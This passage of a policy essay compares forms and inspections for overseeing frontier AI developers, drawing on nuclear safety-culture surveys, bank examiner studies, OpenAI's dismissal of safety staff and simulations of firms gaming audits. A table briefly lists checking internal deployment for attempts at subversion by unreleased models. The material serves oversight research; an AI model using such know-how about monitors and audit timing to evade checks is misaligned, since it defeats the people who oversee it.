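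The NRC also counts allegations, safety complaints that workers and others bring to it directly. In 2010 the number from staff and contractors ranged from 1 at some sites to 66 at another. A sharp rise may mean that workers no longer trust the company's own channels. A low count is harder to interpret because workers may have no complaints or be too frightened to make them. The Union of Concerned Scientists blames severe problems at Davis-Besse and at the Millstone plant in Connecticut on managers who ignored workers or retaliated against them.

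Finally, inspectors interview staff during routine inspections about whether they would feel free to raise a concern. At a plant in serious decline, an NRC team makes its own assessment of the culture, using interviews, group discussions and observation alongside any survey the operator has carried out.

### What a survey of 63 nuclear sites found

Morrow and colleagues had unusually good data for checking whether the results of such surveys are related to a plant's record. In the summer of 2010, surveyors invited 6,333 randomly chosen workers at US nuclear plants to complete an online questionnaire. About 48% responded, which left 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, or 97% of those operating. Workers rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 7, including one that nuclear safety takes priority over production goals at their station. Morrow and colleagues dropped weak or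 repetitive statements, averaged the ratings of the remaining 60 for each site, and compared the averages with the plant's record in 2010 and 2011.

Sites with better culture scores tended to have fewer unplanned shutdowns. The correlation was −0.37 in the same year and −0.27 in the following year, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Across 11 measures of performance in two years, 13 of the 22 correlations were statistically significant. Those 13 ranged in size from 0.26 to 0.45, so in those cases culture scores accounted for 7% to 21% of the variation in performance.

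A correlation of 0.37 is informative, but it is only weak evidence about a single plant. If both measures followed a bell curve, a site in the worse half for culture would have about a 62% chance of being in the worse half for shutdowns. With only 63 sites, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.57.

The scores predicted the following year's results less well. When Morrow and colleagues used all nine questionnaire topics together to predict the next year's NRC measures, the topics explained 6% or less of the variation in six of the seven measures, after correcting for the number of topics. They explained 39% of the variation in the seventh, allegations. Workers who rate their workplace badly are apparently more likely to complain to the regulator a year later, which is useful to know but is not the same as predicting an accident. The overall culture score had no significant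 correlation with the rate of injuries at work in either year.

Morrow and colleagues caution that one round of a survey can't show that culture causes performance, and they know of no established score that separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one. Some of their performance measures are also inspectors' opinions, since a labelled finding already contains a judgement about habits at the plant. An older study from Brookhaven National Laboratory, *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, had a less encouraging result, because its special "safety culture" scale did not distinguish between groups within a plant that its researchers expected to differ.

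Nobody could repeat the 63-site exercise on frontier developers. With six companies, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be distinguishable from chance.

### Would staff answer the same way if the score mattered?

The same data give a strong argument for a staff survey. People at the same plant disagree a great deal, and the published figures imply that only about 6% of the variation in individual answers came from differences between plants. Averaging the answers of 46 people, the typical number per site, gives a fairly repeatable score, with a reliability of about 0.73 out of 1. If an inspector put the same questions to 12 people, the reliability would be about 0.42, and much of what the inspector took for the company's culture would reflect the temperaments of those employees.

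A survey is also cheap, it can be anonymous, and the regulator can ask the same questions every year to compare a company with its own past. It would reach people whom managers would not choose for an interview. At Davis-Besse, an experienced resident inspector thought well of the programme that was failing. An inspector can choose the 12 people who matter most and ask follow-up questions, so the comparison is a little unfair to interviews. But a regulator that relies on impressions alone has no obvious way to rebut it.

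The nuclear workers had no reason to make their survey answers look better, because the NRC did not rate plants on the results. The site averages were also close together, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.22 points. If one in five workers at an average plant had moved up a single step, say from "somewhat agree" to "agree", the plant's score would have risen by 0.2, enough to move it from the middle of the industry to about the top fifth.

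Employees of frontier developers often own shares in the company. If a poor score could delay a release, they would lose money by reporting a poor culture, and managers could remind them of this without openly asking for better answers. Scores would probably be most inflated where staff feel the most pressure to please, so a bad company could score higher than a mediocre one. This prediction follows from Campbell's argument about social statistics, and nobody has tested it at an AI company. Even with nothing at stake, some questions drew answers too favorable to be useful. Statements about the respondent's own responsibility for safety averaged 6.54 out of 7, and these scores were unrelated to most measures of the plant's performance.

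In its anonymous survey of staff at six frontier developers, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) tells respondents that it will not compare or rank companies, so making an employer look better or worse "does not help or hurt". That probably gets franker answers, but regulators won't be able to use the report AIWI promises to identify which company to worry about.

A regulator could get some of both by running the survey itself, keeping company scores confidential, attaching no penalty to them and using them only to choose which teams to interview. The questions should be about events. Loyalty is less likely to distort answers to "In the past six months, did a manager tell you to finish a safety test by a launch date?" than to "Does management value safety?" The regulator would have to withhold results for small teams, because in a team of five everybody can guess who gave the angry answer.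 Carroll's *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process* describes a nuclear plant department that used a culture survey in this spirit, to prompt its staff to examine what was wrong.

### Grading the documents

Without access to staff, outsiders can grade only what companies write down or choose to tell them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so readers who disagree can check the evidence, which is more than most ratings allow.

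The scores were low, ranging from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap was wider on governance, with a median of 20% against a possible 75%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

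Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, that scoring required subjective judgement, and that companies may not do what they wrote. They also found many phrases like "may consider" attached to serious steps such as pausing development, and a company can hardly break a promise worded that way. A low score therefore shows that a company has promised little, but a high score does not show whether its managers keep their promises when a rival releases a model.

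The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index with 33 indicators. Some cover whistleblowing, which is closer to culture. In the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), three of eight companies scored 10 for explicitly protecting staff who report breaches of a safety framework, and the other five scored 0. All eight scored 0 for regular training on how to report concerns and for having an outsider certify the system.

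Some of those zeros may reflect secrecy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI pointed to a public policy when the institute asked, Anthropic and xAI said theirs were private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. For Anthropic, the institute had to rely on a short public summary and the company's own replies. A written policy also may not work in practice. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, an appeal from the same year, drew on interviews with AI company insiders, many of whom did not know about their employer's internal reporting channels or did not trust them.

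### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's written protections for staff who raise concerns go further than most. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, prohibits retaliation and provides an anonymous reporting line. It encourages staff to report gaps in testing or in the launch process, and it protects anyone who goes to an outside authority in good faith. If a standard template included a yes-or-no question about each of these provisions, the company could truthfully answer yes to all of them.

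Around the start of October 2026 OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to audit it.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

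The researchers dispute this. Korbak says the company told him orally that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang says OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's oversight bodies, says she had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. It says she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and checked with his managers throughout.

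In a later version of events, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

An outsider can't tell who is right, and the policy's text fits both accounts. The policy lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties and unauthorized use of alternative communication channels as examples of misconduct. Staff may always turn to regulators, the police, legislators and other government bodies, but this doesn't cover METR or Redwood. An employee may discuss a safety problem with METR if the company has authorized the conversation, but the policy doesn't explain how far such authorization goes. In their letter, the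 researchers ask OpenAI to set this out "so that no one has to guess".

For a regulator interested in culture, what the remaining staff now believe matters more than who wins the dispute. Even if OpenAI is right about every fact, its researchers may have concluded that a candid call with an outside tester could get them fired. Korbak and colleagues say that former coworkers are "afraid to speak", but the three have an interest in the dispute and don't say how many people are afraid. Before the firings, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a public petition about pacing frontier development, which shows that many were then willing to take a public position under their own names.

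An inspector could test whether safety staff know what they may say by giving five written cases to 30 of them, chosen at random, and comparing their answers with the official ones from the company's lawyers. One case might read, "A METR tester messages you to ask why a result changed between drafts. May you answer without asking a lawyer?" If only eight of the 30 match the lawyers on most cases, staff do not know the rules, even if the policy is good. If staff are consistently more cautious than the lawyers, fear is a likelier explanation than ignorance of the rules.

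Brundage and colleagues class safety culture among the slower-moving things that auditors can assess periodically. That is usually sensible, but the dismissed researchers describe norms that changed within about a month. A template could help by recording how many safety staff left in the quarter and how many of them the company dismissed, both of which are easy to count. Companies sometimes have good reason to fire people, so neither number shows that the culture is bad, but three dismissals from one safety group would justify a visit that week.

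### The record of a decision and the reasoning behind it

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats sent OpenAI a letter citing a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. According to Constantin, the lawmakers complain that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter left out the warnings. Speed may have been a reasonable priority, but judging that requires finding out what the executives knew and how they weighed it.

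A template can record who approved a decision, which evidence they had, whether anyone objected and how long they took. A company that has to file these facts will at least keep them. They don't settle whether the reasoning was sound, and neither does the outcome, because a decision can turn out well or badly however carefully it was made.

Bank supervisors judge a bank's culture and the quality of its decisions mostly by talking to people. Thomas Eisenbach and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York describe how supervisors of large banks meet regularly with managers. A supervisor can ask a banker to explain a decision, then put the same question to the risk officer who was supposed to challenge it. If the banker cites a stress test that the risk officer has never seen, the supervisor has found a gap in the review that their signatures would not have shown.

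Suppose a developer, invented for the purpose, files the following record of a release.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release the model to all customers on 24 March |
| Approved by | Chief executive, head of research, head of safety and general counsel, on 19 March |
| Evidence | Six capability evaluations and a safeguard test, complete on 7 March |
| Safeguard test | 2 failures in 200 attempts (1%); the company's limit is 2% |
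| Dissent | One written objection, dated 14 March, attached |
| Response | Considered on 19 March; monitoring of users will cover the remaining risk |
| Time taken | 12 days from the last test report to approval |

Every field is complete and true. An official who knows statistics could still raise one doubt without an inspection, because 2 failures in 200 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3.6%, well above the limit. A member of the testing team made a similar point in her objection, with better data. When she let simulated attackers keep rephrasing their requests, the safeguards failed in 16 of 400 attempts, or 4%.

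An inspector then interviews people separately. The head of sales, who signed nothing, mentions that on 3 March the company promised its largest customer the 24 March date. That was four days before the safeguard test finished and 11 days before the dissenting analysis arrived. The head of safety remembers that the meeting on 19 March was about which fixes the engineers could finish by the 24th. When the inspector asks what failure rate would have stopped the launch, the four people who approved it give four different answers. Nobody had checked whether monitoring could recognize an attacker who keeps rephrasing a request. An email to the customer and the calendar entry for the meeting confirm the dates.

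The objection had almost no chance of changing the release date, yet an official reading the form would have believed that four senior people had spent five days weighing it. The interviews do not prove that the release was wrong, since the tester's simulated attackers may have been far more persistent than real ones, and the monitoring might have worked.

The regulator could respond by adding a field for the date the company first told anyone outside about the launch. The answer would be clear and could be checked against an email, so the field would catch a company that carelessly made the same mistake. But a company that knew about the field could keep the launch date informal until after the approval meeting, even though everyone in the room knew it, and only an interview would reveal this.

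A company could also use its own inspectors. Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board, and other large companies have used them for decades. In Gomez and colleagues' scheme, the auditors would examine release gates, the safety committees, how staff escalate warnings, and who can override controls. They would read policies and meeting papers first, then incident records, test results and interviews with staff. In the invented case, an auditor would start from the tester's objection and ask who received it, when, and what they did differently as a result.

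This kind of audit costs even less than an audit of security controls, and there are few decisions to review. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases come roughly every 110 days. At that rate a company makes three or four such decisions a year, so an auditor could reconstruct all of them rather than a sample. A regulator overseeing six developers could reconstruct all of their decisions too, around 20 a year.

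Internal auditors are in a weak position to challenge a launch date that the board itself wanted, and Gomez and colleagues note that it is hard for them to stay independent in fast-moving companies still led by their founders. Having outside specialists work alongside an in-house head of audit would help somewhat. A regulator would still need to read the auditors' working papers and choose for itself whom to interview, because a list drawn up by the company would leave out people such as the head of sales.

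## How far can inspectors' judgement be trusted?

An inspector may learn in an interview of a promise to a customer that no form mentions, but a second inspector could hear the same story and consider it unimportant. Even if a template can't capture how good a decision was, an inspector may also judge it badly. Nobody has measured how consistently inspectors judge AI companies. But US bank examiners have graded thousands of banks on the same five-point scale for decades, so researchers can check how often examiners agree.

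### Same bank, different examiner

A 1994 law let federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used these rotations to compare how the two groups graded the same banks between 1996 and 2010. The schedule did not depend on a bank's condition, so federal examiners were no more likely than state examiners to arrive when a bank was in trouble. The banks were mostly small, and all had good ratings of 1 or 2 when they entered the rotation.

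Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse, while state examiners made 55% of upgrades. A bank's rating therefore tended to worsen after a federal visit and recover after a state one. The gap appeared in all six components of the rating and was widest for management, which depends most on opinion. Ratings of an AI developer's safety culture may vary in the same way, because safety culture resembles a bank's management much more than its capital.

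Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues doubt that the difference between federal and state examiners is a sensible division of roles, with one strict and the other approachable, because state examiners were undoing federal downgrades and were most lenient when the local economy was weak. States with more lenient examiners also had higher bank failure rates and costlier failures. The researchers attribute the leniency to state examiners' concern for local jobs and credit, and to a shortage of money and trained staff. The state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), sent them comments on an early version of the paper. Two of the four researchers worked at Federal Reserve Banks at the time, and the Federal Reserve is one of the stricter regulators.

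Individual examiners differ too. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Experts?*, estimated that a bank that deserves a 2 has a 4.2% chance at each examination of getting a 3 or worse purely because of who examines it. Over ten examinations, a bank that always deserved a 2 would have about a 35% chance of at least one such rating (1 − 0.958^10). Another 5% of these banks get an undeserved 1 and less attention than they need.

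Much of the disagreement comes from how examiners combine the components. On average they give management about half the weight, but this varies by examiner. Suppose two examiners both grade a bank's management 3 and the other five components 2. If one gives management half the weight, the average is 2.5, which she might round up to 3. If the other gives it a fifth, the average is 2.2, and he would leave the bank at 2.

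Examiners' standards also change over time. Beyhaghi and colleagues compared ratings with those their model predicted from the information on file. On average, examiners were 0.28 of a grade more lenient than predicted during the 2008 financial crisis and 0.08 of a grade stricter in 2014, after Congress had tightened the rules. This 0.36 swing is about 11 times the effect they found for examiners based far from the bank. Some of the swing may be model error, since a bank's figures can collapse faster than examiners can revise its rating.

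### Does closer supervision help anyway?

Inconsistent examiners can still do some good. The Federal Reserve supervises banks through 12 districts, and supervisors in each one give extra time to the largest banks there, so a bank may get more attention than a similar-sized bank in another district. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared such banks. Those that received more attention had less risky loans and suffered less in downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. An earlier summary (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) did find lower returns for shareholders, though in proportion to the lower risk.

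Later researchers who measured strictness instead of attention found larger drawbacks. Beyhaghi and colleagues estimate that a bank's assets shrink by 5.9% when its rating is one grade tougher than predicted. Correia and colleagues found that stricter supervision made bank failures cheaper for the deposit insurance fund but could reduce lending. The two sets of findings are compatible if supervisors' attention burdens banks little and their demands burden them more.

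Tomy (2026), discussing the papers by Beyhaghi and Correia and their co-authors, argues that the evidence on strictness shows only that stricter supervision is effective, not that supervision in general is. Neither paper can establish how much discretion would be best. Tahyar (2025) complained in written testimony to Congress that outsiders can't replicate studies that use confidential ratings. An AI regulator could partly avoid this problem by planning from the start to release old inspection reports to researchers.

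### Capture

Regulatory capture means that officials come to serve the companies they oversee instead of the public. In material capture, the motive is personal gain, typically a well-paid job at the company later. In cultural capture, even completely honest officials can spend so long among a company's staff that they adopt its view of what is reasonable.

The best-known example is a 2009 review of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. After the financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's team interviewed staff and described an institution that deferred to banks. The team found that examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors and that the search for consensus weakened their findings. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) reports that the New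 York Fed did not formally adopt or publish the draft report at the time, and that it became public through the commission that investigated the crisis.

The evidence for material capture is weaker. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at banks. Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, points out that a bank has good reason to hire the most rigorous examiners. He thinks examiners' careers inside the agency matter more than the prospect of a bank job. He has asked many supervisors why they don't pursue unusual worries, and they typically answer that a bank failure is unlikely, whereas departing from the leadership's priorities would immediately affect their careers.

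This leads to what Tarullo calls a paradox. Leaders who want rigorous supervision draw up lists of priorities, and staff protect themselves by working through the lists. They then have little time for unlisted dangers, even though finding those is the main reason to have supervisors. The lists also encourage examiners to write up trivial faults, so a bank can face too many demands and still get too little scrutiny.

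### How US regulators have narrowed examiners' discretion

American bank regulators have recently tried to fix the second of these faults. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalized a rule on when examiners may formally criticize a bank, and it took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). A practice now counts as "unsafe or unsound" only if it departs from accepted standards of prudence and either has materially harmed the bank's finances, is likely to do so, or puts the deposit insurance fund at material risk. The rule sets a similar standard for a "matter requiring attention", a written notice telling a bank to fix something.

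In *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the OCC and FDIC want bank examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, processes and documentation. Supporters told them that a high share of findings had nothing to do with finances and that banks were spending more and more time satisfying examiners. Opponents said that weak procedures are often the first sign of trouble, and that banks would now have reason to improve their financial results at the expense of their controls. The agencies answer that weak procedures had not been an early warning in their own supervisory experience. Examiners may still suggest improvements to them.

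The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). In November 2025 the Fed changed its ratings so that a large bank can count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are "deficient". Since April 2026 its examiners have needed specific approval to review the same issue at several banks at once. Tarullo also cites a report that the Fed would cut its supervisory staff by 30%.

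In 2025 the agencies also told examiners to stop considering reputational risk, the chance that bad publicity will hurt a bank. Critics had complained that the concept was so vague that examiners could use it to press banks into dropping lawful but unpopular customers. Consumer Finance Monitor describes the 2026 rule as another step away from such matters. Tahyar agrees that regulators had used the concept badly.

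Both sides can cite Silicon Valley Bank. Its supervisors concentrated on its procedures for managing liquidity risk while its actual position became dangerous, which supports the agencies' view. 94% of its deposits were uninsured, against about 45% across the industry. But the bank's reported capital was well above the legal minimum, and the clearest warning was about its management. When its own models gave bad results, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of its behaviour. The examiners eventually lowered its overall rating to 3 because they had graded its management 3 and everything else 2. A regulator that discounts judgements of management would have discounted that warning.

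A rule like this would do more damage in AI than in banking, because a bank examiner can at least estimate how much money a bad practice might lose. In the invented release described earlier, the tester found that safeguards failed in 4% of attempts, but nobody could have shown that this was likely to cause a catastrophe. An inspector who had to show that first could not have written a finding about the failures.

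### Remedies for uneven judgement

Regulators have several ways to limit capture and inconsistency, and most of them make inspectors behave a little more like a form.

**Rotation.** Moving supervisors to a different bank every few years interrupts friendships and brings in people with a fresh view. US law also makes senior examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have just overseen. Rotation doesn't make successive examiners agree, though, as the alternating federal and state ratings show. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found that taking turns made supervision more lenient overall than it was before the 1994 law, when federal and state examiners both oversaw these banks in every cycle. Each move also loses some knowledge of the company.

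After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve created a committee of senior supervisors from different cities, economists and market specialists to review the largest banks together. Staff could raise tentative concerns informally, without risking a formal rejection. Tarullo thinks this group is better placed than ordinary teams to spot new dangers, though its success is hard to measure and some participants told him it had become rigid. He considers it too expensive to extend to thousands of banks. Cost would be much less of an obstacle with six AI developers.

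The most direct evidence on written criteria comes from bank examiners. A revised summary of *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) reports that examiners' discretionary judgements predict a bank's deterioration better than a simple model using only hard data. Machine-learning models forecast narrow outcomes better than the examiners did but could not reproduce their overall assessments. Moderate limits on how much weight examiners may give to subjective components made the ratings more accurate and reduced disagreement.

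A bank that disputes a finding should start by discussing it with the examiner, according to *Challenging Banking Agency Examination Results* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Appeals correct only findings that are too harsh, because companies don't appeal lenient ones and the public never sees the findings. To help correct lenient findings, an AI regulator could let inspectors overruled by their colleagues take the matter to a separate panel. Congress's audit office proposed something similar after the 2023 bank failures, and Tarullo describes a process with named officials and deadlines for deciding whether to escalate a concern.

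The benefit of a second inspector's opinion depends on what the regulator does when the two inspectors disagree. Suppose each inspector wrongly flags a sound company 4.2% of the time and misses a real problem 20% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| When the regulator acts | Sound company wrongly flagged | Real problem missed |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector raises a concern | 4.2% | 20% |
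| Both inspectors must raise it | 0.2% | 36% |
| Either inspector can raise it | 8.2% | 4% |

A regulator could let either of two inspectors open an inquiry, which takes a few meetings, but require both to agree before it halts a release. However, two inspectors with the same background will tend to miss the same things, so cultural capture would remove much of the benefit of having a second inspector.

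Regulators can also test inspectors before they begin by having each grade the same invented case files. If the grades differed widely, the regulator could rewrite the grading guide or train the inspectors further, though close agreement would not show that the grades were right.

An AI regulator should standardize how inspectors grade what they find, but let them choose where to look. Bank examiners disagree partly because they weigh components differently, and written criteria can improve that weighing. Tarullo's lists of priorities restrict where staff look, which discourages them from finding the unexpected.

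### Who would inspect the AI companies?

Bank supervisors already struggle with complicated firms. Tarullo doubts that the average supervisor at a large bank has the expertise to detect hidden risks, and the FDIC partly blamed its poor oversight of Signature Bank, which also failed in 2023, on unfilled posts and inadequate skills. AI inspectors would need scarcer skills, and companies would compete to hire the same people. The maximum salary on the general US civil service pay scale is just under $200,000 a year, while frontier developers pay senior researchers several times as much.

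Paying for inspectors is the easier part of the problem. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest banking groups. Assigning 15 inspectors to each of six AI developers would take 90 people. At $500,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost $45 million a year, or $7.5 million per developer. That is about 0.2% of annual AI spending for a company that only just meets the "very large" threshold in the July FRONTIER text, $10 billion over three years. Bank regulators fund themselves without annual appropriations from Congress, and an AI regulator could also charge fees and set its own salaries.

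Finding 90 qualified people who are independent of the companies would be much harder. Many would have worked at a frontier developer or alongside its safety staff, and might find it hard to believe that a respected former colleague had made a bad decision. That experience would also help them understand what companies tell them, so a regulator probably shouldn't exclude them. It could pair them with inspectors from aviation, nuclear power or bank supervision, who know less about models but have seen other organizations explain away a warning.

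The small number of companies also weakens the usual safeguards. The Davis-Besse failure suggests that the same few people should visit every developer, but a ban on working for any company they had inspected would then shut them out of most of the industry. A ban long enough to be effective would deter good candidates, though generous pay during the ban would help.

Trade secrets make it harder to rotate inspectors between companies. An inspector who learns one company's training methods in March could be inspecting its closest rival in June, and companies would reasonably object. Teams that compare companies could mostly examine matters such as who can stop a release and what happens when someone objects to one, which reveal little about how to build a model. The regulator could keep separate specialists for each company's technical secrets, but it could then make fewer comparisons.

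Tarullo suggests that AI may eventually be the best way to make up for supervisors' limited expertise. But a regulator of AI developers would face a conflict of interest, because the strongest models for reading a developer's logs would come from that developer or its competitors.

### Is discretion still the best defence against gaming?

Even if examiners are inconsistent, one argument for inspection is that forms are easier to manipulate. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* studies a bank that approved loans using hard information alone and rewarded its loan officers for volume. When an application fell short of the cut-off, officers increasingly re-entered it until it passed. Loans that had needed more attempts were more likely to default.

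A company can't prepare in this way for a question it doesn't expect. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills goes further and argues that frontier AI warrants supervision because no other form of regulation can achieve the aims of good policy. Another of his conditions is that supervision must be able to succeed. The bank evidence suggests that a supervisor can succeed on average while treating individual companies unfairly.

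Companies can also prepare for predictable inspections. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found that some banks began adjusting their balance sheets before a federal examination, apparently because they knew the stricter examiner was next. An AI regulator should therefore publish its grading criteria but keep the dates and topics of its visits secret.

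## Where does the line fall, indicator by indicator?

The evidence suggests that nearly every indicator has some parts that a regulator can collect on standard forms and others that need an inspector. This differs from the common sorting, which assigns compute, inventories and security controls to forms and the other four indicators to inspectors.

The "deciding test" in the table below is the one of the five tests for a template field that most limits the form. Confidence is high where a row relies on evidence from AI developers or on arithmetic that anyone can repeat, moderate where it relies on a few AI cases or on another industry's experience, and low where it relies mostly on reasoning.

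| Indicator | What a template can hold | What needs an inspector | Deciding test | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations by kind of training, with chip-hours, parameters and tokens | Tracing a total through job logs; borderline cases such as distillation | Validity | High |
| Model inventory | A row for each version that somebody can run, with its owner, safeguards and last test | Matching the rows to what the servers loaded | Defined unit | Moderate |
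| Security controls | Which controls exist; the terms and result of the last attack test | Whether staff follow the rules, and whether an attacker would get through | Validity | Moderate |
| Internal deployment | Unreleased models in use, what they may do without approval, and how computing is divided | Whether staff understand and check the work; attempts at subversion | Reliability | Moderate |
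| New capabilities | Version tested, attempts, budget, score and human baseline | Behaviour that nobody wrote a test for; whether a model has crossed a threshold | Validity | High |
| Safety culture | Departures and dismissals; a confidential staff survey | Whether people pass on bad news and know what they may say | Staying valid once watched | Low for AI, moderate for nuclear plants |
| Quality of decisions | Who approved, on what evidence, over which objections, and when | Whether the evidence could have changed the decision | Independent record | Low |

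Most template entries record that something exists, when it happened or how much of it there was. Inspectors mostly check whether an entry means what it seems to mean. This is fairly easy for compute, because an inspector with ordinary auditing skills can trace a number through the logs. It is much harder for a release decision, because the inspector has to judge other people's reasoning.

Compute can be reported almost entirely on a standard form, while judging the quality of decisions depends almost entirely on interviews. The common sorting gets both of these right but does worse with security and internal deployment. A company can truthfully list a hundred security controls without officials learning whether a thief could take its model weights. The sorting leaves internal deployment to inspectors, even though companies could fill in several fields about it straight from their records.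 A regulator writing its first template would probably learn more from a list of what unreleased models are allowed to do than from another security checklist.

Even a complete set of accurate fields can mislead, so someone has to check what the fields leave out. Brundage and colleagues describe how an auditor can assess one part of a company correctly and still misjudge the company as a whole. The auditor might find the best-known product well controlled but never look at an internal tool with broader permissions, or might test a well-protected public service but not the exposed systems behind it that store the model weights.

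### Following the odd numbers

In a triggered inspection, officials visit a company because of a value on its form. Good triggers would include chip-hours that no listed model accounts for and several dismissals from one safety team in a quarter. A field can be a useful trigger even if it measures danger badly, because it only has to show officials where to ask first.

The best evidence for letting inspectors choose their targets comes from India. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which an environmental regulator doubled the inspection rate for some factories but had to assign the extra visits at random. The sample was 960 industrial plants in Gujarat, according to a page on the experiment by J-PAL, a research network. The factories that got extra visits complied only slightly better than the others. When officials chose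 for themselves, they visited half the plants less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the paper estimates that the visits officials chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have, even though the officials had poor information about which plants were polluting.

A regulator that inspects only when it sees warning signs depends on companies not learning what those signs are. Many regulators have nonetheless concluded that they should not inspect at random, and *Risk-based regulation for all* (2022) describes a consensus that random inspections are not a good option.

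Suppose five developers each file every quarter, for 20 filings a year, and four of the 20 hide a serious problem. Officials flag two of those four, along with two of the 16 sound filings. They can carry out four inspections, and inspectors find a hidden problem three times in four. If they inspect the four flagged filings, two will have real problems, and inspectors will find 1.5 of them on average. If they instead inspect four filings chosen at random, an average of 0.8 will have a problem, and inspectors will find 0.6.

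If companies learn what triggers a visit and officials flag only a tenth of the bad filings, triggered inspections find 0.3 problems on average, half as many as random ones. Part of the drop comes from having fewer flags to follow, about 2.4 a year. But officials also flag bad filings (one in ten) less often than sound ones (one in eight), so a flag is mild evidence that nothing is wrong, and each triggered visit finds slightly fewer problems on average than a random one.

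| Use of the four visits | Problems found while the trigger works | Problems found once companies avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow every flag | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Draw four filings at random | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Follow two flags, and draw two of the unflagged filings | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In this example, splitting the visits is never the best choice or the worst, and officials can't easily tell which column applies. A year with few flags looks the same whether the companies are behaving well or have learned to file clean forms. Only random visits go to companies whose forms look fine. Two random visits a year are far too few to estimate how many problems the trigger misses, but finding one serious problem at an unflagged company would be reason enough to change the trigger.

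### Do companies really behave better when they know someone is looking?

Under the Clean Air Act, some American air-quality monitors ran only one day in six, on a published schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare those days with the other five, and found significantly worse air when the monitors were off. Pollution dropped briefly on monitored days, especially when a city was at risk of breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on those days, so local governments may have helped coordinate the reductions. The monitors could have measured the air accurately on the days they ran and still have understated pollution overall.

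If an AI developer reported how much of its AI-written code people had checked in the last week of each quarter, it could raise that figure without misreporting anything by checking more code that week. Officials can prevent this by choosing the sample dates themselves after the quarter has ended.

*A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates companies gaming AI audits. A company reports a score in each of twelve rounds, and an auditor checks some of them. In one version, the company knows the audit dates, so it reports honestly on those dates and adds five percentage points to its score on all the others. The auditor never sees a discrepancy. Auditing every round after the first suspicious result did not help, because the company stayed honest on the two dates certain to be audited and never aroused suspicion. Auditors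 began to detect the false scores only when they chose the dates at random and kept them secret. Burnat and Davidson chose the companies' tactics rather than fitting them to real firms' behaviour, so the simulation shows which defences can fail but not how often companies cheat.

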